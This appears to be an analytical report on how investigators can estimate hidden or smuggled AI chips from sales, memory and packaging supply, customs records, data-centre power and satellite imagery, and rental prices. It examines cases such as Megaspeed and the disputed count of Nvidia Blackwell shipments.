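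Epoch AI estimates that about 3% of capacity is smuggled. If a list misses 80–90% of capacity, it misses roughly 30 times as many chips as are smuggled, so a chip's absence from the list is very weak evidence that someone is concealing it.

Pilz and colleagues expected Chinese companies to be more secretive because of US sanctions, yet they estimate that their coverage of China was also 10–20%. This estimate relies on the research firm IDC's figure for China's total capacity. If that figure leaves out smuggled chips, the true coverage is lower, and Chinese owners may be more secretive than the estimate suggests.

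### The missing chips at Megaspeed

The residual for a single company can be much more informative. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia within three years of its founding. It imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to *Who is Megaspeed?* (Thairath Online, 2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Nvidia's inspectors catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to a Bloomberg passage that Epoch AI quotes.

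The difference is 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports. Neither number depends on dividing Nvidia's revenue by an uncertain price, so this gap is harder to dismiss as an estimation error than the worldwide residual, but it doesn't show where the chips went.

Some of the chips in the gap may have arrived after the inspections. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025 alone. If those chips are part of the 136,000 and arrived after the inspections, they explain about a third of the gap. Their declared value of $44,900 per chip is within Epoch AI's price range for the B300, although customs values may include other parts of the racks.

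Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips it had found there. Nvidia also told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. This weakens Nvidia's account, but it doesn't show that the chips are in China, since they could be in an unlisted warehouse.

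Bloomberg later found another shortfall of 50,000 chips. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia had given US officials a count of its hardware partners' chip sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. This gap is in sales records, while the earlier one was between imports and inspections. The two gaps may involve the same chips, or the matching numbers may be a coincidence.

The sales gap also matters for the world total. When customers buy through intermediaries, Nvidia estimates their purchases from order information, product specifications and other records. Epoch AI relies on these estimates to assign chips to hyperscalers. Nvidia probably knows its largest customers much better than it knew Megaspeed, but the Megaspeed case shows that even the manufacturer can lose track of tens of thousands of chips.

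Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but shipping records show that more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips still reached the company in the eight months after mid-July, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The US added Megaspeed to a trade blacklist in November 2026.

Megaspeed denies sending chips to China illegally, and Bloomberg's 2025 investigation found no clear evidence that it had. US, Singaporean and Malaysian authorities are still investigating. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports that the company has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. Matching serial numbers to import records could show which chips are missing. Because Megaspeed is paying for the inventory, investigators would need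 to check the results themselves.

### Memory and packaging as a ceiling

A different check starts with the parts that manufacturers need to make AI chips. Each advanced chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the processor and memory using a process called CoWoS. Both were scarce for much of 2024 and 2025, so they limited how many AI chips anyone could make:

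maximum number of chips = memory supply × share of chips that survive packaging ÷ memory per chip

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of the $35 billion worth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) produced in 2025. A B300 needs 288 gigabytes of HBM, which cost about $4,300 at $15 per gigabyte. The remaining $3.5 billion worth could therefore have supplied at most about 810,000 B300s, even with no packaging losses. That would have been too little for a secret run of a million B300s, but enough if HBM had cost only $10 per gigabyte.

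The limit is tighter when manufacturers use nearly all the memory. In the last quarter of 2025 the four companies used 97% of it, which left enough for only about 78,000 B300s. But Epoch AI warns that this figure depends heavily on when Nvidia bought the memory in its inventory.

Packaging data provide a partly separate check. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000. In 2025 the four companies used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. The remaining 13% includes unused capacity and chips from other designers, so it doesn't measure secret production.

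These ceilings also depend on the sales model they might be used to check, because Epoch AI calculates the four companies' memory use largely from its estimates of their chip sales. If Nvidia sold 460,000 more Blackwells than the model shows, the extra chips would have needed about $1.3 billion more HBM at 192 gigabytes each. That would fit within the $3.5 billion left over in 2025, so the memory data can't show whether Nvidia's figure or the model is right.

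Component data can't reveal smuggling, because a smuggled Nvidia chip uses the same memory and packaging as a legal one. It is more useful for finding chips that were made but never sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once the US approved exports. Those chips weren't in Nvidia's sales, so subtracting known holdings from total sales would have missed them. At $15 per gigabyte, their memory cost about $1.5 billion, or 4% of the 2025 market for this type of memory. Without the Reuters report, an analyst could easily have mistaken a discrepancy of that size for an error in the model.

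The residual in the memory market does seem to include one large stockpile, of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) held by Chinese companies. The US restricted HBM exports to China at the end of December 2024, and Chinese companies rushed to buy before the deadline. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks that month. If each stack held 16 gigabytes and cost $12–15 per gigabyte, the shipments were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip uses four stacks, so the shipments could have supplied about 1.75 million of them.

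Epoch AI's residual for that quarter was $2.65 billion, or 36% of the HBM market, and it fell to 15% in the next quarter. Epoch AI considers this a sign of the stockpiling. The fall supports that reading, but the rise beforehand is weaker evidence because the residual's share had been 32–36% throughout 2024. Its dollar value rose sharply mainly because the whole market grew by half between the third and fourth quarters. An analyst who looked only at the residual's share would probably have missed the stockpile until after the deadline.

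### Comparing customs records

Two countries normally record the same shipment, once as an export and once as an import. Economists call the paired records mirror trade statistics, and a large difference between them can reveal smuggling or false declarations:

gap = log of exports recorded by the seller's country − log of imports recorded by the buyer's country

Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei used this method in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004). For each product, they compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. The gap between the two was about 3% larger for each additional percentage point of tax. Importers seemed to be understating the value of heavily taxed goods or declaring them as similar goods with lower taxes. The link with tax rates mattered because differences in shipping costs or record-keeping could explain a gap but not why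 it grew with the tax.

Analysts could apply the same method to AI servers, but they might have to look for a gap in the opposite direction. Trading restricted chips is legal in China, so the buyer may have little reason to hide a shipment's contents, while the exporter has a stronger reason to lie. Since July 2025, for example, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance US AI chips. If the exporter declares the servers as ordinary computer parts and the importer declares them correctly, China's recorded imports of servers will exceed other countries' recorded exports. If neither side declares the shipment, there will be no gap.

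Hidden chips could be worth enough to notice in trade data. At $35,000 each, the 280,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 would be worth about $9.8 billion. But customs categories usually combine AI servers with other computers, and import values often include freight and insurance that export values leave out. If two countries trade $20 billion of computers a year, a routine 5% discrepancy would be $1 billion, the value of about 29,000 chips.

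Indirect routes cause further mismatches because import statistics usually name the country where the goods were made, while export statistics name their next known destination. A server made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia could therefore appear in China's records as Taiwanese. Singapore says companies under investigation sent servers through its territory to Malaysia and that the servers did not enter the Singapore market, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Comparing China's total imports with all other countries' exports to China would avoid some of these mismatches but would add up the ordinary discrepancies from every country.

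Individual shipping records are more precise but cover very few of the smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough for about 380 chips at $35,000 each. That is less than 0.1% of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned, so it would miss any that smugglers disguised as other goods.

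Malaysian customs officers are making a narrower comparison for Megaspeed, checking whether chips imported by its local affiliate, Speedmatrix, later left the country. A matching export record would show that particular chips had left. Without one, the chips may still be in Malaysia, or someone may have exported them under a false description.

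## Can electricity use and data-centre records reveal undeclared chips?

Electricity use and building records can show roughly how many chips a large data centre could run, but not whether anyone has declared them. Both are most useful for sites that analysts already know about. Neither reveals chips stored in a warehouse, which made it hard to settle a dispute that began in December 2025 over millions of supposedly missing Nvidia chips.

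### From chips to megawatts and back

A chip's rated power is the most it should draw at full capacity. For sites with Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' combined rating by 1.53 to account for the other parts of the server, by 1.14 for network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

facility power = number of chips × rated power per chip × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4

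Leaving out the last factor gives the site's IT power. Each GPU in a GB200 system has a rated power of about 1.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need:

| What the total includes | Power |
|---|---|
| Chips alone | 120 MW |
| Complete servers | 184 MW |
| All IT equipment | 209 MW |
| Whole facility | 293 MW |

To go the other way, an analyst divides by the same factors. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power could run:

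100 MW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.53 × 1.14) = 47,800 GB200s, or 121,000 H100e

That answer is right only if the building contains GB200s. The next table shows what the same 100 megawatts could support if the building held other chips. The last row scales down Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which mostly uses the company's Ascend 910C chips.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100e |
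|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.09 kW | 47,800 | 121,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Huawei Ascend, mostly 910C | 1.50 kW | 66,500 | 48,000 |

The highest figure is 2.5 times the lowest. This is a serious problem in China, where an analyst may not know whether a building contains Huawei chips or smuggled Nvidia ones.

Electricity meters introduce another error because they record the power that equipment draws rather than the maximum it could draw. If a site's equipment draws 60% of its maximum on average, an average reading of 100 megawatts corresponds to 167 megawatts of installed equipment. An analyst who assumed full use would miss 40% of the chips. If the chip type is also unknown, estimates could range from 48,000 to about 201,000 H100e.

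Analysts can also disagree because they measure power at different points. Ed Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, puts xAI's Colossus 1 at about 300 megawatts and dismisses Epoch AI's figure of 425. Epoch AI's figure is 1.42 times Zitron's, almost exactly the overhead for cooling and losses. Zitron calls his figure total capacity, but the roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s he counts there would need about 290 megawatts before any cooling. His figure is therefore probably an estimate of the site's IT power, and Epoch AI's an estimate of its facility power.

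Confusing servers with chips can cause a much larger error. The same article converts 2.96 gigawatts of IT power into 284,600 H100s, or 10.4 kilowatts each, which is about the power of a whole server with eight H100s. At 1.45 kilowatts per chip, 2.96 gigawatts would power about 2 million H100s.

### Sizing a data centre from above

Epoch AI finds most data centres through company announcements, news reports and other databases, then buys satellite images of them. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

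The cooling units are the best guide to size, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the building has to get rid of:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

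Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that real capacity could be half or double the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Where another estimate was available, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch AI adjusted the model using those same cases, so they aren't an independent test. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

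Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers. The two need different models, and using the wrong one gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Permits provide a partly separate estimate. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the generators' number and power. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, but sometimes far fewer, especially at the largest AI data centres. Zitron nevertheless adds up the generators at three of the buildings at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and treats the total, 225 megawatts, as a generous estimate of capacity. One of those buildings has 13 generators and another has 47. If the first has fewer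 because it has less backup, rather than lower capacity, the total is too low.

Combining several sources can narrow the range considerably. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Dividing by 1.4 to convert facility power to IT power gives 105 megawatts. Zitron's sources told him the IT power was 103 megawatts.

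Outside the US, analysts often have no permits to consult, and companies' descriptions may be incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company descriptions.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Analysts can use the images to estimate a site's IT power even when its owner publishes little. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The northern buildings had few or no cooling towers, so they were unlikely to contain many powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two groups had dense cooling equipment, enough to support an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power.

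Two other features of the site gave similar figures. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the substation could supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230.

Cottier and Bye then had to work out which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are turning because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also mentions cars parked outside one building. By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be operating. A local government notice suggested that the fourth was complete by late September, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers.

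The images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together supply 81,000 H100e. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000.

The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, while the highest estimate of the site's power is only 1.3 times the lowest. Most of the uncertainty therefore seems to come from converting power into compute. That conversion depends partly on how full the racks are, for which Epoch AI uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76%. This rate covers the whole Horinger development area, including other companies' data centres. If Huawei's three operating buildings were full, they would supply about 107,000 H100e.

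The study demonstrates well how to estimate a site's size, but it doesn't test whether analysts could discover a secret site. Huawei itself had announced the campus, and Xataka's report describes it as part of a national programme.

### Undeclared chips in visible buildings

An analyst can know a building's location, size and operator and still miss smuggled chips inside it. Another site in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 221 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists the owner of the site's chips as "possibly" ByteDance and estimates 123,000 H100e, assuming Huawei made the chips. A building with the same power but filled with GB200s would supply about 267,000 H100e, and its cooling equipment could look the same from above.

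Satellite images can put an upper limit on the compute at a site, but estimating the actual amount depends on sales records, which are least reliable for smuggled chips. Identifying the chips in a building requires an inspection, a leak or a purchase record.

Many sites are also missing from the lists. In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had put coverage at 44% in September, based on 86 sites. Both estimates are well above the 10–20% that Pilz and colleagues covered in 2025, but they still leave about half of all AI compute unlocated.

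Epoch AI warns that data centres under 100 megawatts could together contain a significant share of AI compute. Buyers of smuggled chips could easily use such sites. A room with 5 megawatts of IT power can run about 3,400 H100s, so about 190 such rooms could run all 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025. Each room would be below the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images become reliable.

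Undeclared chips could also be hidden in ordinary data centres. Suppose a cloud company has a building with 40 megawatts of IT power, mostly for websites and business software. A power estimate that is off by a factor of 1.4 could miss another 16 megawatts, enough for 11,000 H100s. The owner could also replace ordinary servers with AI servers without increasing the building's total power. Even some purpose-built AI sites are hard to measure, since standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious external cooling fans.

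### The missing Blackwells

The dispute began in October 2025, when Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters. In December, a commentator who posts on X as Kakashii argued that this couldn't be right, because Nvidia's revenue seemed to account for only about 4 million Blackwells and American data centres didn't seem to have enough power for 6 million. Benzinga's *Michael Burry Asks For Photos Of Warehoused Nvidia GPUs* summarises the argument.

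A forum post titled *Data Centre news* (2025) reproduces the power calculation:

1. Assume that 65–70% of the 6 million GPUs went to the US, which is 3.9 to 4.2 million.
2. Estimate that they need 8.5 to 11 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.
3. Compare that with the capacity built in the US, which was 3.8 to 4.2 gigawatts in 2024 and 4.5 to 5 gigawatts in 2025.

Kakashii put the two years' total at 8.5 gigawatts "at best", although the upper ends of the ranges add up to 9.2. Either way, Blackwells would have needed nearly every new data centre in the country, with nothing left for Google's or AMD's chips. Kakashii added that, because of power delays, only about half the capacity was ready within the calendar year.

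Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, shared the thread and asked for photographs or other proof of Nvidia GPUs in mass storage. He said some people had contacted him but that he needed more.

The main explanation was that Huang counted each chip twice, which Epoch AI traces to the two dies, or pieces of computing silicon, in each Blackwell package. The actual number of chips was 3 million. According to SemiAnalysis' *Jensen math changes every year*, Nvidia planned to start counting by dies with its next generation, Rubin.

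Kakashii's power figures work out to 2.2 to 2.6 kilowatts per GPU, which is reasonable for a whole package but about double what is reasonable for a die. The table repeats the calculation with 3 million chips and also shows the result with Epoch AI's overheads, which give 2.93 kilowatts per chip for the whole facility.

| | 6 million GPUs | 3 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the US | 3.9–4.2 million | 1.95–2.1 million |
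| Power needed, Kakashii's figures | 8.5–11 GW | 4.3–5.5 GW |
| Power needed, Epoch AI's overheads | 11.4–12.3 GW | 5.7–6.1 GW |
| Left from 8.5 GW, Kakashii's figures | 0 to −2.5 GW | 3.0–4.2 GW |
| Left from 8.5 GW, Epoch AI's overheads | −2.9 to −3.8 GW | 2.4–2.8 GW |

After the correction, the new data centres had enough power for the American Blackwells, even with Epoch AI's higher overheads. The correction also resolved the revenue puzzle. Kakashii was right that Nvidia's sales were too low for 6 million GPUs, and the true number was even lower than the 4 million in the thread.

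The correction doesn't prove that all the chips were running, because some of the 8.5 gigawatts may not have been ready. Most of the capacity delayed in 2024 should have opened in 2025, so it makes sense to count all of 2024's capacity and half of 2025's. That gives about 6.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the Blackwells needed. Counting only half of both years' capacity is too low an estimate. It would leave 4.25 gigawatts and, with Epoch AI's overheads, a shortage of 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts, which is enough to power about 500,000 to 650,000 Blackwells.

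Other chips needed some of that power, including the H100s and H200s that Nvidia was still selling. But owners could also install Blackwells in older buildings or use them to replace older chips. These adjustments could total a gigawatt or more in either direction, so the corrected calculation is consistent with either no unplugged Blackwells or several hundred thousand.

### How many chips are unplugged?

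Some chips were waiting for power. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he had chips he couldn't plug in because he lacked "warm shells", meaning data-centre buildings ready for servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. He didn't say how many chips.

Zitron has made the strongest claim about the number. In May 2026, he reported in Where's Your Ed At that he had searched for data centres that developers started in 2023 or 2024 and found few that were finished. He concluded that at most 1 million of the 3 million Blackwells were in service and that the other 2 million were in warehouses.

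Zitron's main example was Microsoft. Nadella had reported adding about a gigawatt of capacity in each of the two previous quarters, but Zitron could find only about 342 megawatts, all at the Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft's other announced projects were mostly unfinished, and some had barely begun. The company didn't answer his questions about where the new capacity was.

Zitron's search shows how little of this construction outsiders can confirm. It also found real delays, including projects still unfinished three years after construction began. But failing to find a building is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Even Epoch AI, which has a team of researchers and uses satellite images, locates only about half of the world's AI compute. Zitron accepts that most working Blackwells are probably in converted older data centres, and that Microsoft rents space from other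 companies. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin told him that Microsoft's capacity exists but isn't public.

The search also compares a worldwide number of chips with a list of mostly American sites. If Kakashii's assumption about exports is right, about a million of the 3 million Blackwells went to other countries. Zitron's own *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* (Where's Your Ed At) had estimated that 3 gigawatts of IT capacity opened in 2025. That would be enough to run 1.4 million GB200s at 2.09 kilowatts each, if they used all of it.

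Some of Zitron's shortcuts weaken his own case. He multiplies 3 million chips by 1,200 watts and calls the resulting 3.6 gigawatts IT load, but that figure covers only the chips. Including the rest of the equipment would raise it to 6.3 gigawatts. If as little capacity had opened as he claims, even fewer Blackwells could be running than he suggests.

Zitron proposes a better test, which uses companies' accounts. A company starts to depreciate equipment, or spread its cost over its useful life, only when it puts the equipment into service, so chips in a warehouse don't add to depreciation. Zitron assumes that a B200 costs $50,000 and has a useful life of 24 quarters. In his example, depreciation rises by $400 million a quarter, which implies 192,000 chips with a combined rating of 230 megawatts. He takes this as a reason to doubt Microsoft.

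But $400 million was Google's increase. Microsoft's quarterly depreciation rose by $969 million, from $9.198 billion to $10.167 billion:

$969 million × 24 = $23.3 billion of new equipment

At $50,000 each, that buys 465,000 B200s with a combined rating of 558 megawatts. Adding the rest of the servers and the network brings the total to about 970 megawatts of IT power. Dividing the same spending by Epoch AI's typical cost for servers and networks, $26 billion per gigawatt, gives about 890 megawatts. Both results are close to the gigawatt that Nadella reported for that quarter.

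This calculation is rough. Microsoft's depreciation also includes buildings and ordinary servers, which would make the AI capacity smaller, but old equipment that reached the end of its life would hide some of the new equipment. Still, Zitron's method supports Microsoft's claim better than his own.

Installation delays explain many idle chips, but not two million sitting idle for so long. If Nvidia had shipped the 3 million Blackwells evenly over four quarters, a three-month delay would have left 750,000 waiting to be installed at the end of October 2025, and a six-month delay would have left 1.5 million. By May 2026, however, buyers had held all of those chips for at least six months. For two million to still be idle, most would have to have taken much longer to install than the three or four months that Epoch AI usually assumes.

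Delays of that length are possible. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, notes that Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI didn't release a model trained on GB200s until at least December 2025. Lockwood takes this as a sign that new GPUs need about a year to start earning revenue. But part of that year went into training the model, so the chips were already drawing plenty of electricity before they earned revenue.

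Long storage is also expensive. Lockwood cites an analysis that found the value of a GPU's work falls by 70–80% in two years, or about half in the first year. Two million Blackwells at $40,000 each cost $80 billion, so storing them for a year would waste about $40 billion. Companies might accept some of that loss to secure scarce chips, but they would have a strong reason to resell or move most of them.

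Zitron suspects that Nvidia sells chips years before customers can use them, possibly through "bill-and-hold" deals, in which a seller records a sale but keeps the goods for the customer. But Nvidia wrote in an internal memo from November 2025, quoted in Zitron's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, that it records revenue when it ships a product and that customers generally have to pay soon after delivery. Nvidia took an average of 53 days to collect payment. Prompt payment suggests that customers wanted the chips, but they could still have stored them.

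SemiAnalysis also rejects a widely repeated estimate that only 5 of the 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity due to open in the US in 2026 were under construction, and says the figures behind it are wrong by multiples. The firm has a stake in the argument because it sells its own data-centre model, but it also reports serious delays, including an Oracle site delayed until 2029.

Amazon's internal emails from August 2026 are the best documentary evidence of a large unplugged stock. Zitron's figure of two million is about 17 to 22 times the 90,000 to 120,000 GPUs in that month's delivery. A stock of several hundred thousand across the industry would fit ordinary delays and what Microsoft and Amazon have said, but two million would require much longer delays than anyone has documented.

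Electricity data can't narrow that range, because stored chips draw no power. A warehouse that holds them doesn't need special cooling or a large substation, so it looks like any other warehouse from above. Depreciation figures can help with large listed companies, but a private firm or a foreign government may publish no accounts. For their stockpiles, investigators would need delivery records or access to the warehouse.

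## What evidence separates a hidden holding from ordinary market movement?

Serial numbers, inspections and court records can show that a particular hidden holding exists, but rental rates seldom can. Growing demand, long contracts, expensive servers and electricity shortages push rates up much as a hidden stockpile would. The rise in rates during 2026 is a useful test case because data exist for several types of chip and contract.

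### How much did rents rise?

By late October 2026, every chip that Ornn tracks cost more to rent than in January. Asianet Newsable reports increases of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200, 65% for the RTX PRO 6000 and 35% for the H100. These figures come from charts that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made from Ornn's data. Sternstein (2026) notes in the accompanying commentary, *Charts of the Week*, that even the A100 had become more expensive, and dates the surge from April.

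*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that rents have risen since January by 143% for the H200, 111% for the B200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100. But Sternstein gives 9% to 143% as the range by which current rents exceed what they would be if each chip had lost value evenly over six years. The Russian article's figures therefore probably come from the wrong chart, and the H100's rise was closer to 35% than to 54%. Its report that H100 and B200 rents first fell to about 23% below their January level may have the same problem.

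Indexes also differ on which chip's rental rate rose most. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports that Silicon Data's H100 rate rose about 50%, from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in early August, while its B200 rate rose 10–20%, from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. The B200 therefore rose less than half as much as the H100 on Silicon Data's figures, but more than three times as much on Ornn's. The periods differ by almost three months, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Ornn's B200 price had already more than doubled in the spring.

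SemiAnalysis found that contract rental prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November from the month before, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports that Ornn's on-demand rate for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

### Five explanations

The simplest explanation for the rise is that people used more AI. Providers measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Sternstein reports that token use on OpenRouter began to climb steeply in the spring, levelled off in late summer and jumped again in October. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic, but Anthropic's revenue growth also suggests that use increased. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter.

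Long contracts can also empty the short-term market, since chips on renewed contracts don't return to it. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they agreed to two or three years earlier, in some cases until 2028. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz (2026).

In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were also heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. As a result, some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters, which SemiAnalysis describes as withheld supply. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reports that a further price increase will apply to servers shipped from early 2027.

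New chips also need data centres and electricity. 董, in *顶尖风投a16z*, reports that partners at a16z expect new data centres to need about 44 gigawatts by 2028, while electricity grids may add only about 25. They also describe auctions of thousands of GPUs that lasted several days, and scalpers who asked four times the original price. That would be a sign of hoarding, the last of the five explanations. a16z had just launched a fund to invest in AI infrastructure, so it has an interest in describing a severe shortage.

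Hoarding can happen openly. SemiAnalysis writes that cloud companies buy hardware early because they expect prices to rise, and that customers with on-demand chips refuse to give them back. A secret stockpile would affect rental rates in the same way, so the table groups open and secret hoarding together.

| | More token demand | Long contracts | Expensive memory and servers | Too few powered sites | Hoarding or a hidden stockpile |
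|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older and newer chips | All rise, especially those that run large models well | Those under long contracts rise most | Older chips rise as substitutes for new ones | All running chips rise | The hoarded model rises most |
| Short and long contracts | Both rise | Short ones rise more | Both rise, since new servers must pay for themselves | Short ones rise more if new sites will open soon | Short ones rise more if traders expect the chips to return |
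| Regions | Similar everywhere | Similar everywhere | Similar everywhere | Worst where the grid is full | Worst where the hoarder buys |
| Utilisation | Running chips busy | Chips reserved, some of them idle | Running chips busy | Running chips busy, others in storage | Running chips busy, others in storage |
| Resale | Few servers for sale | More subletting | Used servers gain value | More uninstalled servers for sale | Few for sale, then a sudden batch |
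| Delivery times | Longer | Longer to rent, unchanged to buy | Longer | Short for servers, long for running capacity | Longer while the hoarder is buying |

### Which predictions can the data check?

Rents for older and newer chips can rise at different rates because of ordinary demand or because of a hidden buyer. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. If its rent rose by 160% while the H100's rose by 35%, customers might have wanted memory much more than extra calculations, as they would if they were running larger models, but a secret buyer of H200s would create the same gap. List prices at the neocloud Nebius rose more evenly. On 1 October it raised its on-demand rates by 17% for the H100, 20% for the H200, 19% for the B200 and 21% for the B300, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

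In April, when the B200 cost $1.80 an hour more than the H200, Tunguz took the widening gap as a sign that older chips lose value when new models need newer ones. By October the H200's rental price had risen by a larger percentage than the B200's, contradicting that interpretation.

Under Feng and Stiller's cost assumptions, buying and maintaining the hardware accounts for $2.02 of the $2.64 full cost of an H100-hour. A 15% increase in hardware prices therefore adds about $0.30, or 11%, to the full cost. That increase alone can't explain a rise of 120% or 160%, though higher server prices can have a larger effect if they lead cloud companies to delay whole clusters.

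Hoarding would have to be very large to explain the rise by itself. If the elasticities of demand and supply add up to 0.3, as in a nearly sold-out market, hoarders would have to have withdrawn about 9% of the H100 market and 29% of the H200 market. If they add up to 1, the shares would be 30% and 96%. Customers can switch between models, which makes demand for any one of them more elastic and the required shares larger. A smaller stockpile could still have contributed to the rise.

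SMM reports that a one-year H100 rental in north-western China cost 87,000 yuan per server per month in October. Four- and five-year contracts there cost 75,000 to 76,000 yuan in August. The premium of about 15% for the shorter term would fit long contracts, a temporary lack of sites or hoarding, although some of it may reflect two months of rising prices.

For the H200, however, long contracts were hardly cheaper. SMM's *Indexes trade flat across the board* describes an offer of 256 servers for five years at 128,000 yuan a month, and SMM later found 64 for five years at 132,000. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* describes a customer who wanted up to ten servers right away and had a budget of just under 134,000. Sellers who offer so small a discount for five years apparently don't expect the shortage to end soon. But SMM warns that similar offers in the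 region had run into delivery problems, so some of the servers may not have been available.

The November fall shows a clearer difference by contract length. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% within weeks, according to NOWnews. Eugene Cheah, the head of Featherless AI, had agreed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. On-demand rates fell by less than 10%.

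A sudden release of hidden chips should lower on-demand rates most, because those chips compete with today's supply. A larger fall in long-contract rates suggests instead that customers expect compute to be cheaper in later years. The evidence is thin because it compares two people's accounts with an index. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes a better source, which measures spot, one-year and two-year rates separately, but those data don't identify what causes the differences.

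Utilisation is hard to interpret because providers can say that customers have reserved every chip, but can't always say whether the chips are in use. A company that rents 1,000 GPUs and leaves half of them idle makes the market look just as full as one that uses all 1,000. Electricity readings from inside the data centre would show the difference, but providers don't publish them.

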